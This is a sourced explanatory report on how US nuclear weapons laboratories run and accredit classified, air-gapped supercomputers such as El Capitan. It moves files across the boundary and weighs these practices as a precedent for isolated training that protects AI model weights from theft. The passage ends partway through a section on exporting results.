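# Classified supercomputing at US nuclear weapons laboratories as a precedent for isolated AI training

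## What the weapons laboratories compute and why AI developers might copy them

Three US national laboratories, Lawrence Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia, design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons. For decades, these weapons laboratories have run some of the world's largest computer simulations on machines with no connection to the internet, because the programs, the inputs and many of the results are secret. Companies that train advanced AI models on very large computers now have a related problem, because a finished model is a set of files that a spy could copy, and foreign intelligence services have good reason to want it. One proposed remedy is to train models on isolated machines, much as the weapons laboratories run their simulations.

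### The laboratories and their contractors

Los Alamos, in northern New Mexico, began in 1943 as the secret town where the Manhattan Project designed the first atomic bombs. Livermore, in California, opened in 1952 as a second design laboratory. These two are responsible for the nuclear explosives package, the part of a weapon that produces the nuclear explosion. Sandia engineers most of the other parts. A federal grand jury put Los Alamos's share at about 85 per cent of the US arsenal in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico's 1999 *Indictment* of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist.

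The federal government owns the sites, and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Department of Energy, oversees them. A university or company hires the staff and manages the work under contract. According to NNSA's *National Nuclear Security Administration System of Management and Operating Contracts*, this arrangement goes back to the Manhattan Project, when the Army used contracts to attract scientists, and Congress wrote it into law in 1946. The document lists the present contractors as Lawrence Livermore National Security (since 2007), National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia (since 2017), and Triad National Security at Los Alamos (since 2018).

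Contractors can lose the work. The University of California ran Los Alamos alone for most of the laboratory's first 75 years, the trade publication Exchange Monitor reported in 2018. A partnership between the university, the engineering firm Bechtel and others won the contract in 2006, but NNSA ended it early after a series of safety and management mishaps. The university then returned as one of Triad's three members, which NNSA (2022) lists as Battelle Memorial Institute, the Texas A&M University System and the University of California. NNSA also grades each contractor every year. Its *LANL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) assesses Triad under an award-fee contract, in which the fee depends on the assessment.

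The weapons laboratories are only a partial parallel for an AI company. Private contractors employ the laboratories' staff, but the government owns the secrets and the computers, pays for the security, and can replace a contractor that neglects it. An AI company owns its models and has to pay for their protection itself, while competing with rivals that may spend less on security.

### Why simulation became central

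At the height of the Cold War, the United States had more than 30,000 nuclear warheads and exploded about one a week at a desert site in Nevada, as Reis, Hanrahan and Levedahl (2016) recount in *The big science of stockpile stewardship*. The tests let designers check their predictions directly. In 1992, President George H. W. Bush signed a bill that imposed a nine-month moratorium, which President Clinton later extended. The last test, Divider, took place in September 1992.

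The warheads remained in service, and somebody still had to judge whether they would work as they aged. Explosives and plutonium change over time, and factories replace worn parts with new ones that differ slightly from the originals. In 1995 the Energy Department launched a computing programme, now called Advanced Simulation and Computing, to manage the shift from certifying weapons by testing to certifying them by computation. *High-Performance Computing for National Security*, a Los Alamos overview, describes the aim as developing codes and hardware far faster than the commercial market would have done on its own.

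The programme's first machine was ASCI Red, which Sandia deployed with Intel in 1996. It was the first computer to reach one teraflops, or a trillion calculations per second, according to Sandia Lab News (2024). El Capitan, which came online at Livermore in 2025, exceeds two exaflops, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Road to El Capitan*. That is about two million times as fast as ASCI Red.

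A weapons simulation works somewhat like a weather forecast. The program divides the device into small cells and calculates quantities such as pressure and temperature in each, over and over, at tiny time steps. Researchers can't check the results against a new nuclear explosion, so they compare them with old tests and smaller experiments. The laboratories have relatively few full-scale experiments and a limited number of underground tests to learn from, according to NNSA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023).

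Training a large AI model resembles this work in ways that matter for isolation. Both can occupy thousands of processors for days or weeks, and both depend on fast links inside the machine. Neither needs the internet for the calculation itself. They also share some suppliers. *NNSA, HPE, NVIDIA to Build 2 Supercomputers at Los Alamos National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, will supply the next Los Alamos machines.

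### What a weapons researcher works with

The files on these machines fall into four groups. Source code models the physics of the explosion. Input files, or input decks, give the exact dimensions, geometry and materials of one particular device. Physics data files hold the properties of those materials, along with measurements from past tests; the set at issue in the Lee case included data from more than 1,000 nuclear tests, according to testimony before the Senate Intelligence Committee. The fourth group is the results of each run, which can also reveal how a weapon behaves.

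An input deck would give a thief something close to a blueprint of a working weapon, while source code is a general tool, useful to someone who already has a design to try out. The two are much more useful together. A government *Statement for the Record* on the Lee case quotes a Los Alamos expert, Dr Younger, who testified that the codes, their databases and an input file, combined with a person who knew how to use them, could "in the wrong hands, change the global strategic balance". The government was arguing that Lee's conduct was grave, so the testimony it chose is probably at the alarming end. Younger's condition about a knowledgeable user also applies to stolen AI models.

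### The vocabulary of classified computing

Most of this material is Restricted Data. The Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry defines this as all information, unless the government has declassified it, about designing, making or using atomic weapons, producing special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or using that material to produce energy. The Atomic Energy Act gives the government powers to enforce these restrictions that a private AI developer does not have.

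The Department of Energy's Q clearance lets its holder see Restricted Data up to Top Secret, but only if the holder also has a need to know the particular information. The department's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* equates a Q with a Top Secret clearance elsewhere in government, and adds that even Secret Restricted Data requires a Q. Only US citizens can apply. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *The DOE Personnel Clearance Process*, a federal agency investigates the applicant's background and NNSA decides whether to grant the clearance. Sandia learns the decision but not the reasons.

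A classified network is one that the government has approved for classified information and that stays separate from the internet and from a laboratory's unclassified network. Such a network can connect many sites, as does SIPRNet, which the Defense and State Departments use for information up to the Secret level. People far from the machine that stores a file may therefore be able to access it.

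*Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007) defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that are not physically connected and exchange data only manually, under human control. Its example is a person who carries a disk across a room from one computer to another. An air gap thus permits boundary transfers, meaning movements of code, data or results between the classified and unclassified sides, but a person must carry them out, often with removable media such as tapes, disks or flash drives.

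Accreditation is the formal approval for a system to handle classified information. According to definitions collected by NIST, the US standards institute, a senior official authorises the system to operate and explicitly accepts the remaining risk, based on an agreed set of controls. The approval covers only the configuration the official reviewed, which does not include drives added or ports opened later.

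### Model weights and isolated training

An AI model's weights are the numbers, many billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model performs its tasks well. The software that runs a model is simple by comparison, so most of what a company spends on chips, electricity and research goes into producing the weights. A state that copied the weights could run the model without bearing those costs, remove its safeguards with further training, or search it for weaknesses. As in Younger's condition, it would need suitable chips and capable engineers.

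AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) says that model weights are in the terabyte range and that copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. In one respect weights are a more tempting target than weapons codes, because they are already the working product. A stolen code can help produce a design, but the thief still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium and build the weapon.

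The same article describes five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, ranging from defence against hobbyists to defence against the most capable states. An intelligence service in one of those states may employ more than 1,000 people in cyber-espionage. While its hackers probe the network, other staff can try to recruit employees, tamper with hardware before delivery, or try to infer a model's design from a building's power use and electromagnetic emissions. Sella Nevo, who led the RAND work, thinks an AI project would need the highest level only if it were so strategically important that such a service had to be kept out.

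One response is to train models in isolation, on computers with no live connection to outside networks. Staff would copy the training data and software in, run the training inside, and release only what a reviewer had approved, perhaps a table of test scores. The model's weights would stay inside. AI Frontiers suggests data centres modelled on the sealed rooms in which US agencies handle their most sensitive intelligence, with armed guards and no phones or flash drives. Isolation also makes outside software harder to use. Ahrens and colleagues warn that NNSA can't easily rely on entirely open or commercial AI tools because it must keep national-security data safe, and an isolated company would face a milder version of that difficulty whenever its engineers wanted a new software library.

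### Training, internal research and serving customers

Training is probably the easiest part of an AI company's work to isolate. A run takes weeks or months, most of its data can go in at the start, and a fairly small team looks after it. Isolation is harder if the model has to practise on live websites or outside software, because the company must then build copies of them inside.

Research within the company could slow badly if everyone who works on the model had to do so in a sealed building. Many people test the model, modify it and compare versions, often several times a day, and each experiment may call for new code. Nevo thinks this concern is overstated. He told AI Frontiers that most work at AI companies would not require direct read access to the full weights of the leading model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. A researcher who only needs the model's answers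 could send it questions through a narrow, monitored interface. One who studies its internal workings needs more access than that, and the effect of isolation on this kind of research is the hardest to estimate.

Isolation would also make staffing harder. AI Frontiers cites a count in which nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, based on where they earned their first degrees. A citizens-only rule like Sandia's would exclude those who have not become US citizens, and long background checks would delay others. Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted in the article, expects that top engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead.

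A model served to customers over the internet is not behind an air gap. Nevo says that no reliable method yet exists for connecting an AI system to the internet while ensuring that nobody can use the connection to extract its weights. Researchers have already recovered parts of an OpenAI model purely by sending it queries. A competitor can also copy much of a model's behaviour without touching the original files, by training a smaller model to imitate its answers, which is called distillation. The weapons laboratories do not let the public run their codes, so their experience applies to training and internal research but not to serving customers. A company that kept training and internal research behind an air gap could still lose the model through the copies it serves to customers, unless it served only weaker models or found a better way to protect the deployed ones.

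### Two claims, and two kinds of thief

People who cite the weapons laboratories as a precedent may mean that large-scale computing research can be done in isolation, or that isolation protects secrets. The laboratories' history could support both claims, one, or neither. Scientists might do excellent work behind an air gap and still lose files, or they might lose nothing because the rules were so burdensome that little work got done. Evidence on secrecy is harder to interpret than evidence on productivity, because the public record contains only the losses that somebody noticed.

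How well an air gap protects a file depends on who tries to take it. Shirey distinguishes an outside attack, by someone with no authority to use the system, from an inside attack, by someone who has that authority but uses it in a way its grantor did not approve. Here, "insider" means the second kind of person and also employees who mishandle secrets through carelessness or for convenience, with no wish to help a foreign power. An air gap protects best against a remote outsider, who has no network path to the files. It protects much less against an insider, whose ordinary duties may include carrying data across the gap.

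A foreign service can also turn the harder problem into the easier one by recruiting an employee. Anne Neuberger, the National Security Agency's chief risk officer after Edward Snowden leaked its files, told AI Frontiers that the agency had to recognise trusted insiders as a threat. It began requiring two authorised people to approve high-risk tasks, and it monitored staff for unusual behaviour. These controls apply to insiders, against whom an air gap offers little protection.

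Investigators of a suspected theft may struggle to determine what kind of thief they are looking for. In early 1999, news reports said that China might have acquired the design of the W88, a modern US warhead. According to the Congressional Research Service's study of the affair, *China*, the FBI's inquiry first focused on Los Alamos, widened beyond it in April 1999, and turned in 2000 to missile secrets and the Defense Department.

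## El Capitan at Livermore: built in the open, then moved to a classified network

An air gap does little to protect a computer from the people who build, repair and use it. For El Capitan, Livermore's largest machine, the laboratory changed who those people were when it moved the machine to a different network. El Capitan spent its first months of use on an unclassified network, where vendors' engineers and researchers on unclassified projects could get it working. In March 2025 Livermore moved it to the classified network, where it now runs weapons simulations.

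### Ordering the machine

The purchase nearly failed for lack of money, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's history of its computing centre. Livermore bought El Capitan jointly with Oak Ridge and Argonne, two Energy Department science laboratories, and Oak Ridge issued the request for proposals in early 2018. A machine of this class would cost about $600 million, but a federal planning document included only $250 million for NNSA. That March, Energy Secretary Rick Perry visited Livermore and asked whether the weapons programme was really going without such a machine. The laboratory then asked for about $500 million more over five years and got part of it.

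Livermore and Oak Ridge both chose the supercomputer maker Cray, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) soon absorbed. Livermore expected its machine a year after Oak Ridge's, so it pressed for a newer processor. The chipmaker AMD brought forward its MI300A, which combines a general-purpose processor and a graphics processor in one package. AnandTech's *El Capitan Supercomputer Detailed* reported that the expected speed had risen from 1.5 to 2 exaflops seven months after the original order. Technical problems and the pandemic then pushed deployment into fiscal 2024. Livermore pays for its large machines in instalments, and a new federal approval process for that financing put the schedule at risk again.

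HPE and AMD could do all this without seeing a weapons code. The codes, input decks and results are secret, but Livermore has published details of the machine's chips, network and power demand. Livermore also had to rebuild the electricity and cooling supply. That project finished in 2022, cost about $100 million and provides 85 megawatts, according to Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan*.

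### Installation and the open phase

From 2021 the laboratory practised on small early versions of the machine. *CORAL-2 EAS-3 Deployment (Level-2 Milestone 7907)* describes one of them, rzVernal, which Livermore put on its Restricted Zone, an unclassified network with tighter access rules. It put two similar machines, Tioga and Tenaya, on its open and classified networks. The classified machine let weapons programmers start adapting secret codes to the new hardware well before the main machine arrived.

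According to *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025), compute blades for the full machine, the trays that hold the processors, arrived from March to May 2024, and HPE staff installed them. System administrators got access in June. The first users followed over the Collaboration Zone, Livermore's open network, and the laboratory formally accepted the machine in October. Chris Brady, an HPE system architect, told Auten and Epperly that five or six people can cable a smaller system in a few days, but El Capitan's cabling took months.

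Before the move, the laboratory had to show that at least three of the weapons programme's unclassified codes would run on El Capitan. One of them, Ares, ran a fluid-mixing simulation of 97.5 billion cells with four times the throughput of Sierra, Livermore's previous flagship, on half as many nodes (the smaller computers that make up the machine). Researchers also used the open phase for a tsunami early-warning system that won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading award in supercomputing (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026).

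The open phase makes faults easier to fix. When a program crashes on an unclassified machine, the laboratory can send the error records and the program itself to the vendor's specialists, wherever they work. On a classified system, those records may contain secrets. Auten and Epperly note that when vendors help with bugs in compilers (the programs that translate source code into machine instructions) on classified systems, staff have to take particular care.

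Outside researchers could log in to El Capitan over the network, but few people could visit it in person. A reporter from the technology site ServeTheHome photographed the machine with a phone on the day of its dedication in January 2025. The site's article, *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025), presents this as an exception, since the area normally bars phones and other electronics.

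During the open phase, someone could tamper with the hardware or firmware and leave an implant that might remain when the machine moved to the classified network. An air gap would make it hard for the implant to send data out, but it could still corrupt results or stay inactive until someone carried a drive across.

### The move to the classified network

In December 2024, Livermore officials told reporters that El Capitan would move to the classified network in mid-March (Salem 2024, *Wrap up*). They kept to that schedule, and LeGendre and Bertsch's job records for the open phase stop on 16 March 2025. The first classified users were running jobs by that summer, about a year after the first blades arrived.

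After the move, results could leave the classified network only through a reviewed transfer. Unclassified research went to Tuolumne, a companion machine with the same architecture and a tenth of El Capitan's size, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory keeps for that purpose. Programmers can develop and debug unclassified code on Tuolumne, then move a working version to El Capitan.

A classified machine can also do work that is not secret. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's history, researchers there used a large part of Sierra in December 2021 to redesign an existing antibody in under three weeks, after the Omicron variant of the coronavirus had made the available antibody treatments ineffective. Sierra had probably been on the classified network for nearly three years by then. An AI company could likewise run ordinary research on an isolated cluster if it had a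 way to release the results.

El Capitan is connected to other systems on the classified side of the air gap. Users at all three weapons laboratories run simulations on it, and Livermore also hosts the main data centre for a new classified computing hub that serves the wider weapons complex (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Classified connections can be very fast. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *RFP Technical Requirements Document for ATS-5* (2024) sets a minimum of 100 gigabytes per second in each direction between the laboratory's next large machine and the site's networks. At that rate, a one-terabyte file of model weights would leave the machine in ten seconds. The file would still be behind the air gap, but it might be on a system that many more people can reach.

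### Vendor staff and broken parts

Large computers break frequently, and the people who can repair them often work for the vendor. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Security and Site Access Provisions* (2024) sets out the general rules for outside firms. In the site's Limited Areas, the zones behind inner fences or controlled doors, a worker without a clearance needs an escort, and the firm must give three business days' notice. A worker can enter alone only with a personal clearance and an employer that holds a facility clearance, which depends on a review of foreign ownership and influence. Foreign nationals need written approval even to pass the outer fence. Nobody may take a personal phone into the most secure spaces.

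Los Alamos applies these principles in its 2024 requirements for a supercomputer. Uncleared US citizens may help install the machine if the vendor pays for escorts, but the staff who support it on site afterwards need Q clearances. The vendor must keep enough spare parts at the laboratory for two weeks of normal repairs, plus spare nodes equal to at least 1 per cent of the machine. It must also supply a small separate cluster for diagnosing faulty nodes. Most repairs can then take place inside the security area, without waiting for a delivery or sending a node back to the factory.

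The rules vary between machines. For a batch of smaller standard clusters in 2020, the three laboratories expected repair staff to need only uncleared badges, according to the published answers in Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Request for Proposals B640169* (2020). Under the same answers, failed memory modules of the ordinary kind can go back to the vendor because they lose their contents when the power goes off. Hard drives and solid-state drives keep their contents, and some motherboards and network cards can store passwords or configuration details. The vendor must document what such a part can hold before the laboratories will consider returning it, and laboratory security staff must approve any procedure for clearing it. The laboratories said they preferred to return as many parts as security allowed.

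This distinction would apply to an AI cluster. During training, a model's weights sit mostly in memory that is erased when the power goes off. Engineers also periodically save complete copies, called checkpoints, to drives so that they can restart after a failure. A drive that had held a checkpoint could not safely go back to its manufacturer under warranty.

Livermore also reduced its dependence on the vendor's software. About three years before delivery, it decided to run El Capitan on TOSS, an operating system that the weapons laboratories maintain. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's history gives practical reasons, chiefly that Cray's new software had caused long delays elsewhere and that a laboratory with its own software can buy hardware from more companies. TOSS also suits an isolated machine, because cleared employees can fix it without an outside specialist. Livermore staff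 planned to test updates on Hetchy, one of the small early machines, before installing them on El Capitan.

### What accreditation involves

Accreditation follows the Risk Management Framework, which NIST last revised in full in December 2018 as Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2. The laboratory first describes the system's hardware, software and users, the information it will hold, and every connection to other systems. It then rates the harm that would follow if someone disclosed the information, altered it or made it unavailable.

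These ratings determine a starting set of security controls. NIST's catalogue, Special Publication 800-53, Revision 5 (2020), contains more than 1,000 controls and enhancements, from locks and audit logs to rules about removable media. For classified systems, the interagency Committee on National Security Systems specifies the starting set in its Instruction 1253, revised in 2022. The laboratory adjusts the set to fit its machine and writes a security plan that explains how it will meet each control. Assessors then test the controls and report their findings, and the laboratory lists the weaknesses it still has to fix, with deadlines.

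The authorising official reads all this and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. NIST reserves the role for government personnel, so the contractor that runs Livermore cannot approve its own system. In several 2020 answers to bidders, the contractor's buyers said that the company "is not the Government". Staff monitor the controls after approval, and a significant change, such as a new network connection, can require a new decision.

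The Energy Department's Order 205.1C, issued in May 2019, makes the heads of its main offices responsible for managing cyber risk. NNSA had issued its own supplemental directive on baseline cybersecurity in July 2017. Neither deals specifically with supercomputers, where common security tools that scan every file or encrypt every message may slow a simulation spread across thousands of nodes.

In February 2024 NIST published Special Publication 800-223, on the security of high-performance computing. It divides a supercomputer into four zones, for login, management, computation and data storage, so that each can have controls suited to its work. The login zone is exposed to users and needs the most protection from them, while the computing zone can run with fewer interruptions. In 2025 NIST published a draft companion that adapts 60 of its standard controls to these machines. An AI company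 could use both documents without any connection to the government.

Accreditation certifies only the official's judgement of the risk. It doesn't certify that every user is honest, that nobody can steal the files, or that the machine still matches its description. A mismatch of this last kind became the central problem at Los Alamos in 2006. In its 2024 requirements, Los Alamos asks vendors how staff could compare a running system with its approved configuration at any time, which would help to catch mismatches early.

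El Capitan's readiness review, which LeGendre and Bertsch summarise, was a separate step. It established that the hardware had arrived, the software worked, and the machine was ready to join the laboratory's computing environment.

### Sequoia, Sierra and Lynx

Two earlier Livermore flagships followed the same sequence. IBM's Sequoia arrived in early 2012 and ranked as the world's fastest computer that June. During its open phase, researchers used it to simulate laser fusion and the electrical signals in a human heart. NNSA announced in April 2013 that the move to classified work was complete. *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work* (Johnston, 2013) explains that the early unclassified runs had let NNSA researchers and IBM's computer scientists remove bugs. The heart project continued on Vulcan, a smaller open machine with the same role Tuolumne has now.

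Sequoia's installation shows how much vendor help a new machine can need. Bent pins on its circuit cards could have cost IBM tens of millions of dollars, but its engineers found a way to repair them. Then technicians noticed reddish water in the cooling system. A supplier had sprayed too much paint on the pumps, and flakes were washing through the racks. Staff shut the machine down and spent weeks flushing it, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's history. Repairs like these would have taken longer if every mechanic had needed a clearance or an escort.

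Sierra followed in 2018. Researchers ran astrophysics, climate and medical simulations on it while engineers looked for faulty components, and the laboratory planned to put it behind an air gap early in 2019, as *America’s nuclear arsenal relies on this brand-new supercomputer* (2018) reported. Los Alamos also used its Venado machine for open science before moving it to a classified network.

Lynx, a cluster of 952 nodes, entered production at Livermore in June 2026. Matt Leininger, a senior computing strategist at the laboratory, said that it would handle some classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore*. Whether it had an open phase first is not public. It is also a different kind of machine from El Capitan, built from Dell servers and Intel processors, and its main novelty is a new network from the company Cornelis. Livermore's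 practice of running computers openly before moving them to classified work is well established for its largest and most experimental machines, but there is less evidence about its ordinary clusters.

### Retirement

HPCwire's *Sequoia Decommissioned, Making Room for El Capitan* (2020) reported that Sequoia ran until 31 January 2020 and that Livermore planned to dismantle it over the following months to make room for El Capitan. Sequoia had 55 petabytes of disk storage. Sierra had retired by October 2025. That month, Gonsiorowski told users to move their data before the old file systems closed on 3 November (*LC User Meeting*, 2025).

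The drives are the sensitive part of a retired machine. Los Alamos asks vendors, in its requirements, to offer to remove the computer at the end of its life, and any storage media must then be returned to the laboratory or destroyed to its satisfaction. Laboratories take similar care with less sensitive systems. When Oak Ridge retired the storage attached to Summit, a sister machine to Sierra, staff removed more than 32,000 hard drives and had them shredded, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Retiring and Shredding the Alpine Storage System* (2024).

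### El Capitan beside an AI training site

El Capitan has more than 11,000 nodes with four accelerators each, or about 45,000 accelerators in all. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory says it needs 35 megawatts of power. Nextgov/FCW's *El Capitan supercomputer is ready to handle nuclear stockpile and AI workflows* reported at the dedication that the machine cost $600 million.

OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, is much larger. In March 2025 the site's developer, Crusoe, announced an expansion to eight buildings and 1.2 gigawatts, due for completion in mid-2026. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported that Oracle, which supplies the site's computing to OpenAI, planned to spend about $40 billion on about 400,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for it.

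| | El Capitan | Abilene, as planned for 2026 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerators | about 45,000 | about 400,000 | 9 |
| Power | 35 megawatts | 1,200 megawatts | 34 |
| Cost | $600 million (whole machine) | $40 billion (chips only) | 67 |

The power figures overstate the difference somewhat, because they compare the demand of a single machine with the capacity of a whole campus. The campus's capacity is about 14 times the 85 megawatts that Livermore's upgrade provides. Even so, no weapons laboratory has isolated anything near the size of the largest AI sites. A bigger cluster's network boundary may not be much harder to defend, but more construction workers, technicians and replacement parts have to enter the site.

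The pace of change is a bigger obstacle than the size. Livermore's history estimates that a new flagship takes roughly a year to bring into service and has to overlap with the old one for about 18 months. Sequoia served for eight years and Sierra for about seven. An AI company that adds new chips every few months can't give each addition a year in the open or wait for construction to end before starting secret work.

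The company could instead handle each new block of chips the way Livermore handled El Capitan. Vendor staff would install the block on a separate network, behind its own walls, and the company would use it for less sensitive work until the early faults had shown up. That work could include training minor models or serving customers, so the block would bring in some income in the meantime. Engineers would then erase its drives, reinstall its software from trusted copies and connect it to the isolated cluster. The vendor's installers would have to leave before the connection or stay on under escort.

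Accreditation would be harder to adapt, because each new block changes the system that the official approved. NIST's framework offers a partial solution, type authorisation, in which an official approves a standard design once and staff check that each copy conforms to it. This would work for identical blocks, but not for the links between them or a new generation of chips with different built-in software. Somebody would still have to review the enlarged cluster several times a year, whereas Livermore faces a decision on that scale with each new flagship.

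The practices for repair and disposal carry over most easily. On-site spares, a test cluster for updates, resident engineers and the destruction of old drives all work however often hardware is replaced, although the quantities grow. The open companion machine would also be useful but expensive. It lets outside specialists reproduce faults without seeing secrets, but a companion one-tenth the size of Abilene, the same ratio as Tuolumne to El Capitan, would need about 40,000 accelerators, nearly as many as El Capitan has.

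## How code, data and results cross the boundary at the three laboratories

After El Capitan moved to the classified network, its users still needed files from outside. Weapons codes depend on software that other people write and keep changing. Alegra, a Sandia physics code about 34 years old, relies on roughly 30 outside libraries (Fuller, *Adoption and Usage of Spack in ALEGRA DevOps and Development*, 2023). Compilers, security patches and unclassified measurements must also go in, and publishable results, bug reports and error logs must come out.

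The rules for moving files out of a classified network are much stricter than the rules for moving them in, because an outgoing file can disclose a secret. At Livermore, a user with the right account can send a file into the classified network in about 15 minutes, and nobody has to read it first. To send a file out, the same user needs a senior manager's approval, two reviewers and a tape.

Most of the public detail comes from Livermore. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Access Prerequisites*, most information about computing at Los Alamos and Sandia requires a login at those laboratories. Sandia has published training material and conference slides that provide some of this information. Los Alamos has described how it builds its software, but no transfer manual like Livermore's seems to be public.

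### Livermore's zones

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory divides its computing centre into two physically separate parts, the unclassified Open Computing Facility and the classified Secure Computing Facility. Most unclassified machines are in the Collaboration Zone, which users can reach from the public internet. Users need a private network connection to reach the Restricted Zone, which may hold unclassified information that the government still controls, such as sensitive details of nuclear facilities and naval reactors. The secure facility may hold information up to Secret Restricted Data.

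Livermore split its unclassified side when it wanted to admit more outside collaborators, including foreign nationals from countries the government considers sensitive. It moved the more restricted work to a few separate clusters, according to its notice to users. The laboratory does not let Collaboration Zone machines connect to Restricted Zone machines, but it permits the reverse, according to its *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones, a.k.a. "The Enclave"*. An intruder who took over an open machine therefore could not simply log in from there to a more sensitive one.

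An AI company could grade its networks similarly, with published research in one zone, unreleased products in another, and only the most valuable weights on the isolated side.

### Software and data going in

Livermore moves files between the two facilities through its File Interchange Service. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS) Manual* describes an early version in which operators used tapes in both directions. The laboratory later made a one-way electronic link the normal method for files going in. It built no such link for files coming out, and told users at the time that those files still traveled on tape.

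These devices are called data diodes. A typical one has a light transmitter at one end of a fibre and only a receiver at the other, so no signal can travel back. Livermore's inward route is not an air gap by Shirey's definition, which requires a person to carry the data. Secrets still cannot leave by that route, and it is much faster than tape.

A data diode passes data in only one direction, so the sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived. Sandia engineers had to work around this when they built an automatic system for copying container images, which package a program with the other software it needs, between two networks with different security requirements. In the process described in *The Secure Container Image Mirror* (Grzybowski and Morse, 2023), a scanner checks each image against public lists of known vulnerabilities, and the system holds back any image whose worst flaw exceeds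 a set severity. The sending side then attaches a short code calculated from the file and a secret key. The receiving side repeats the calculation, and a mismatch would indicate damage or tampering.

By 2023 the system had sent hundreds of images for six teams without a mismatch. A typical image took about three and a half minutes to cross, but a transfer could take two and a half days when the diode was working badly. The engineers planned to resend images from time to time in case some had been lost.

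Scanning is unlikely to find a backdoor that a skilled attacker has written for one target, because vulnerability scanners find flaws that somebody has already reported and virus scanners mostly look for code that resembles known malware. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory also makes each user responsible for guarding against viruses and other malicious code in the files they send.

The risk is greatest with software from public sources, because an attacker who corrupts a popular library can reach everyone who installs it. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* argues that isolation controls how software enters a network but does not check what the software contains. Sonatype sells tools for that checking, so it has an interest in the argument, but the point is correct, since an isolated cluster that imports a corrupted library will run it like any other.

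### Keeping software current without the internet

A program that needs 30 libraries usually also needs the libraries they depend on. On an internet-connected computer, a package manager identifies and downloads them all. An isolated machine needs a local copy of the files, called a mirror.

Spack, a package manager that Livermore developed for supercomputers, has built-in support for installing software on isolated machines. Spack's *Tutorial setup* shows a user building the software on a connected machine and making a mirror of its source code. The isolated machine then checks the mirror before it tries the internet. *Fully self contained builds of complex C/C++/Python packages with Spack* (2026) puts the compressed source code for TensorFlow, a widely used AI library, and its dependencies at about 2.4 gigabytes. That figure excludes the libraries for Nvidia's chips and for running across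 many nodes, but moving the software for AI work still seems a small job compared with moving the data.

Fuller extended Spack for Alegra's outside customers, most of whom have to install the code on their own air-gapped systems. One command packages the code and its libraries, and another installs them at the destination. Sandia used a similar approach for its own classified machines, building containers on unclassified networks and moving them across by automated transfer, as Warren reported in *Containers on Production HPC Systems* (2018). Files of 5 to 10 gigabytes worked best. If Sandia had already approved a container's operating system and applications, the container needed no further software approval.

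A small team at Los Alamos keeps the software collection working. It builds several hundred packages in advance, so that installing the whole set takes about 20 minutes. *Spack Based Production Programming Environments on Cray Shasta* (Ferrell, Goetsch and Lapid) reports that the team released changes every two weeks and that users waited weeks for new software. Three people had spent almost a month on an upgrade of Spack itself. Little of that effort came from isolation, because the packages have to work together on any supercomputer. An AI company would have to do most of this work even on a connected cluster, and isolation would add the copying and checking.

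The Defense Department has also been moving away from hand-carried disks. In 2025, its information systems agency won approval to send software from unclassified to classified networks through an Amazon transfer system (Mohseni, 2025, *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers*). Until then, this had often meant burning CDs by hand.

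### A library update and a training data set

Suppose a researcher at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory needs a newer version of a Python library on the classified network. The researcher first installs it on an unclassified machine, which requests it from a shared package store that the laboratory runs with a program called Nexus. If the store lacks that version, it fetches a copy from PyPI, the public index of Python packages, and keeps it. The laboratory copies the whole store to the classified side roughly every weekday morning, so the researcher can usually install the library there the next working day, test it on a small problem, and then use it in a large run.

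This is convenient, but it also lets a corrupted package reach the classified network quickly. One user's ordinary request on the open side would put it in the store. Livermore's public description doesn't mention anyone approving each package, though the laboratory may have checks it doesn't publicise. A more cautious operator could hold new versions for a week or two, since other users often discover malicious packages soon after publication. Urgent security patches would then need an exception.

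The researcher would use the File Interchange Service for a file that isn't in any package index. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory accepts connections to the service only from machines on site. The researcher puts the file in a folder named TO on the unclassified server, and the service queues it for transfer within 5 minutes. The file usually appears in a folder named FROM on the classified server 10 to 15 minutes after submission.

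An AI company could bring in a training data set by the same route, but it would need more capacity. Livermore's link can handle about 1 terabyte at a time, and its tape service can handle 3 terabytes. A text collection of 15 trillion tokens, the word fragments a model learns from, would occupy about 60 terabytes at four bytes per token. A one-way link running at 10 gigabits per second could carry it in about 13 hours. Video would take far longer, so the company might prefer to bring it in on drives and keep them inside permanently.

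Staff would collect and clean the data on a connected machine, convert it to a plain format that can't contain programs, and record a checksum for each file. After the transfer, they would recalculate the checksums inside the isolated system and compare them. The data could still contain text that someone planted to influence the model, which a virus scanner would not detect. Staff have to look for such text before the transfer, while they can still trace a document to its source.

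### Results coming out

Livermore bars most users from sending anything out of the secure facility. Users who need to do so must submit a form signed by a division leader, department head or official in charge of the reviewers. The same form, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), also covers transfers into the facility, which need only a computer coordinator's signature. Permission to send files out lasts a year by default, while permission to send them in does not expire.

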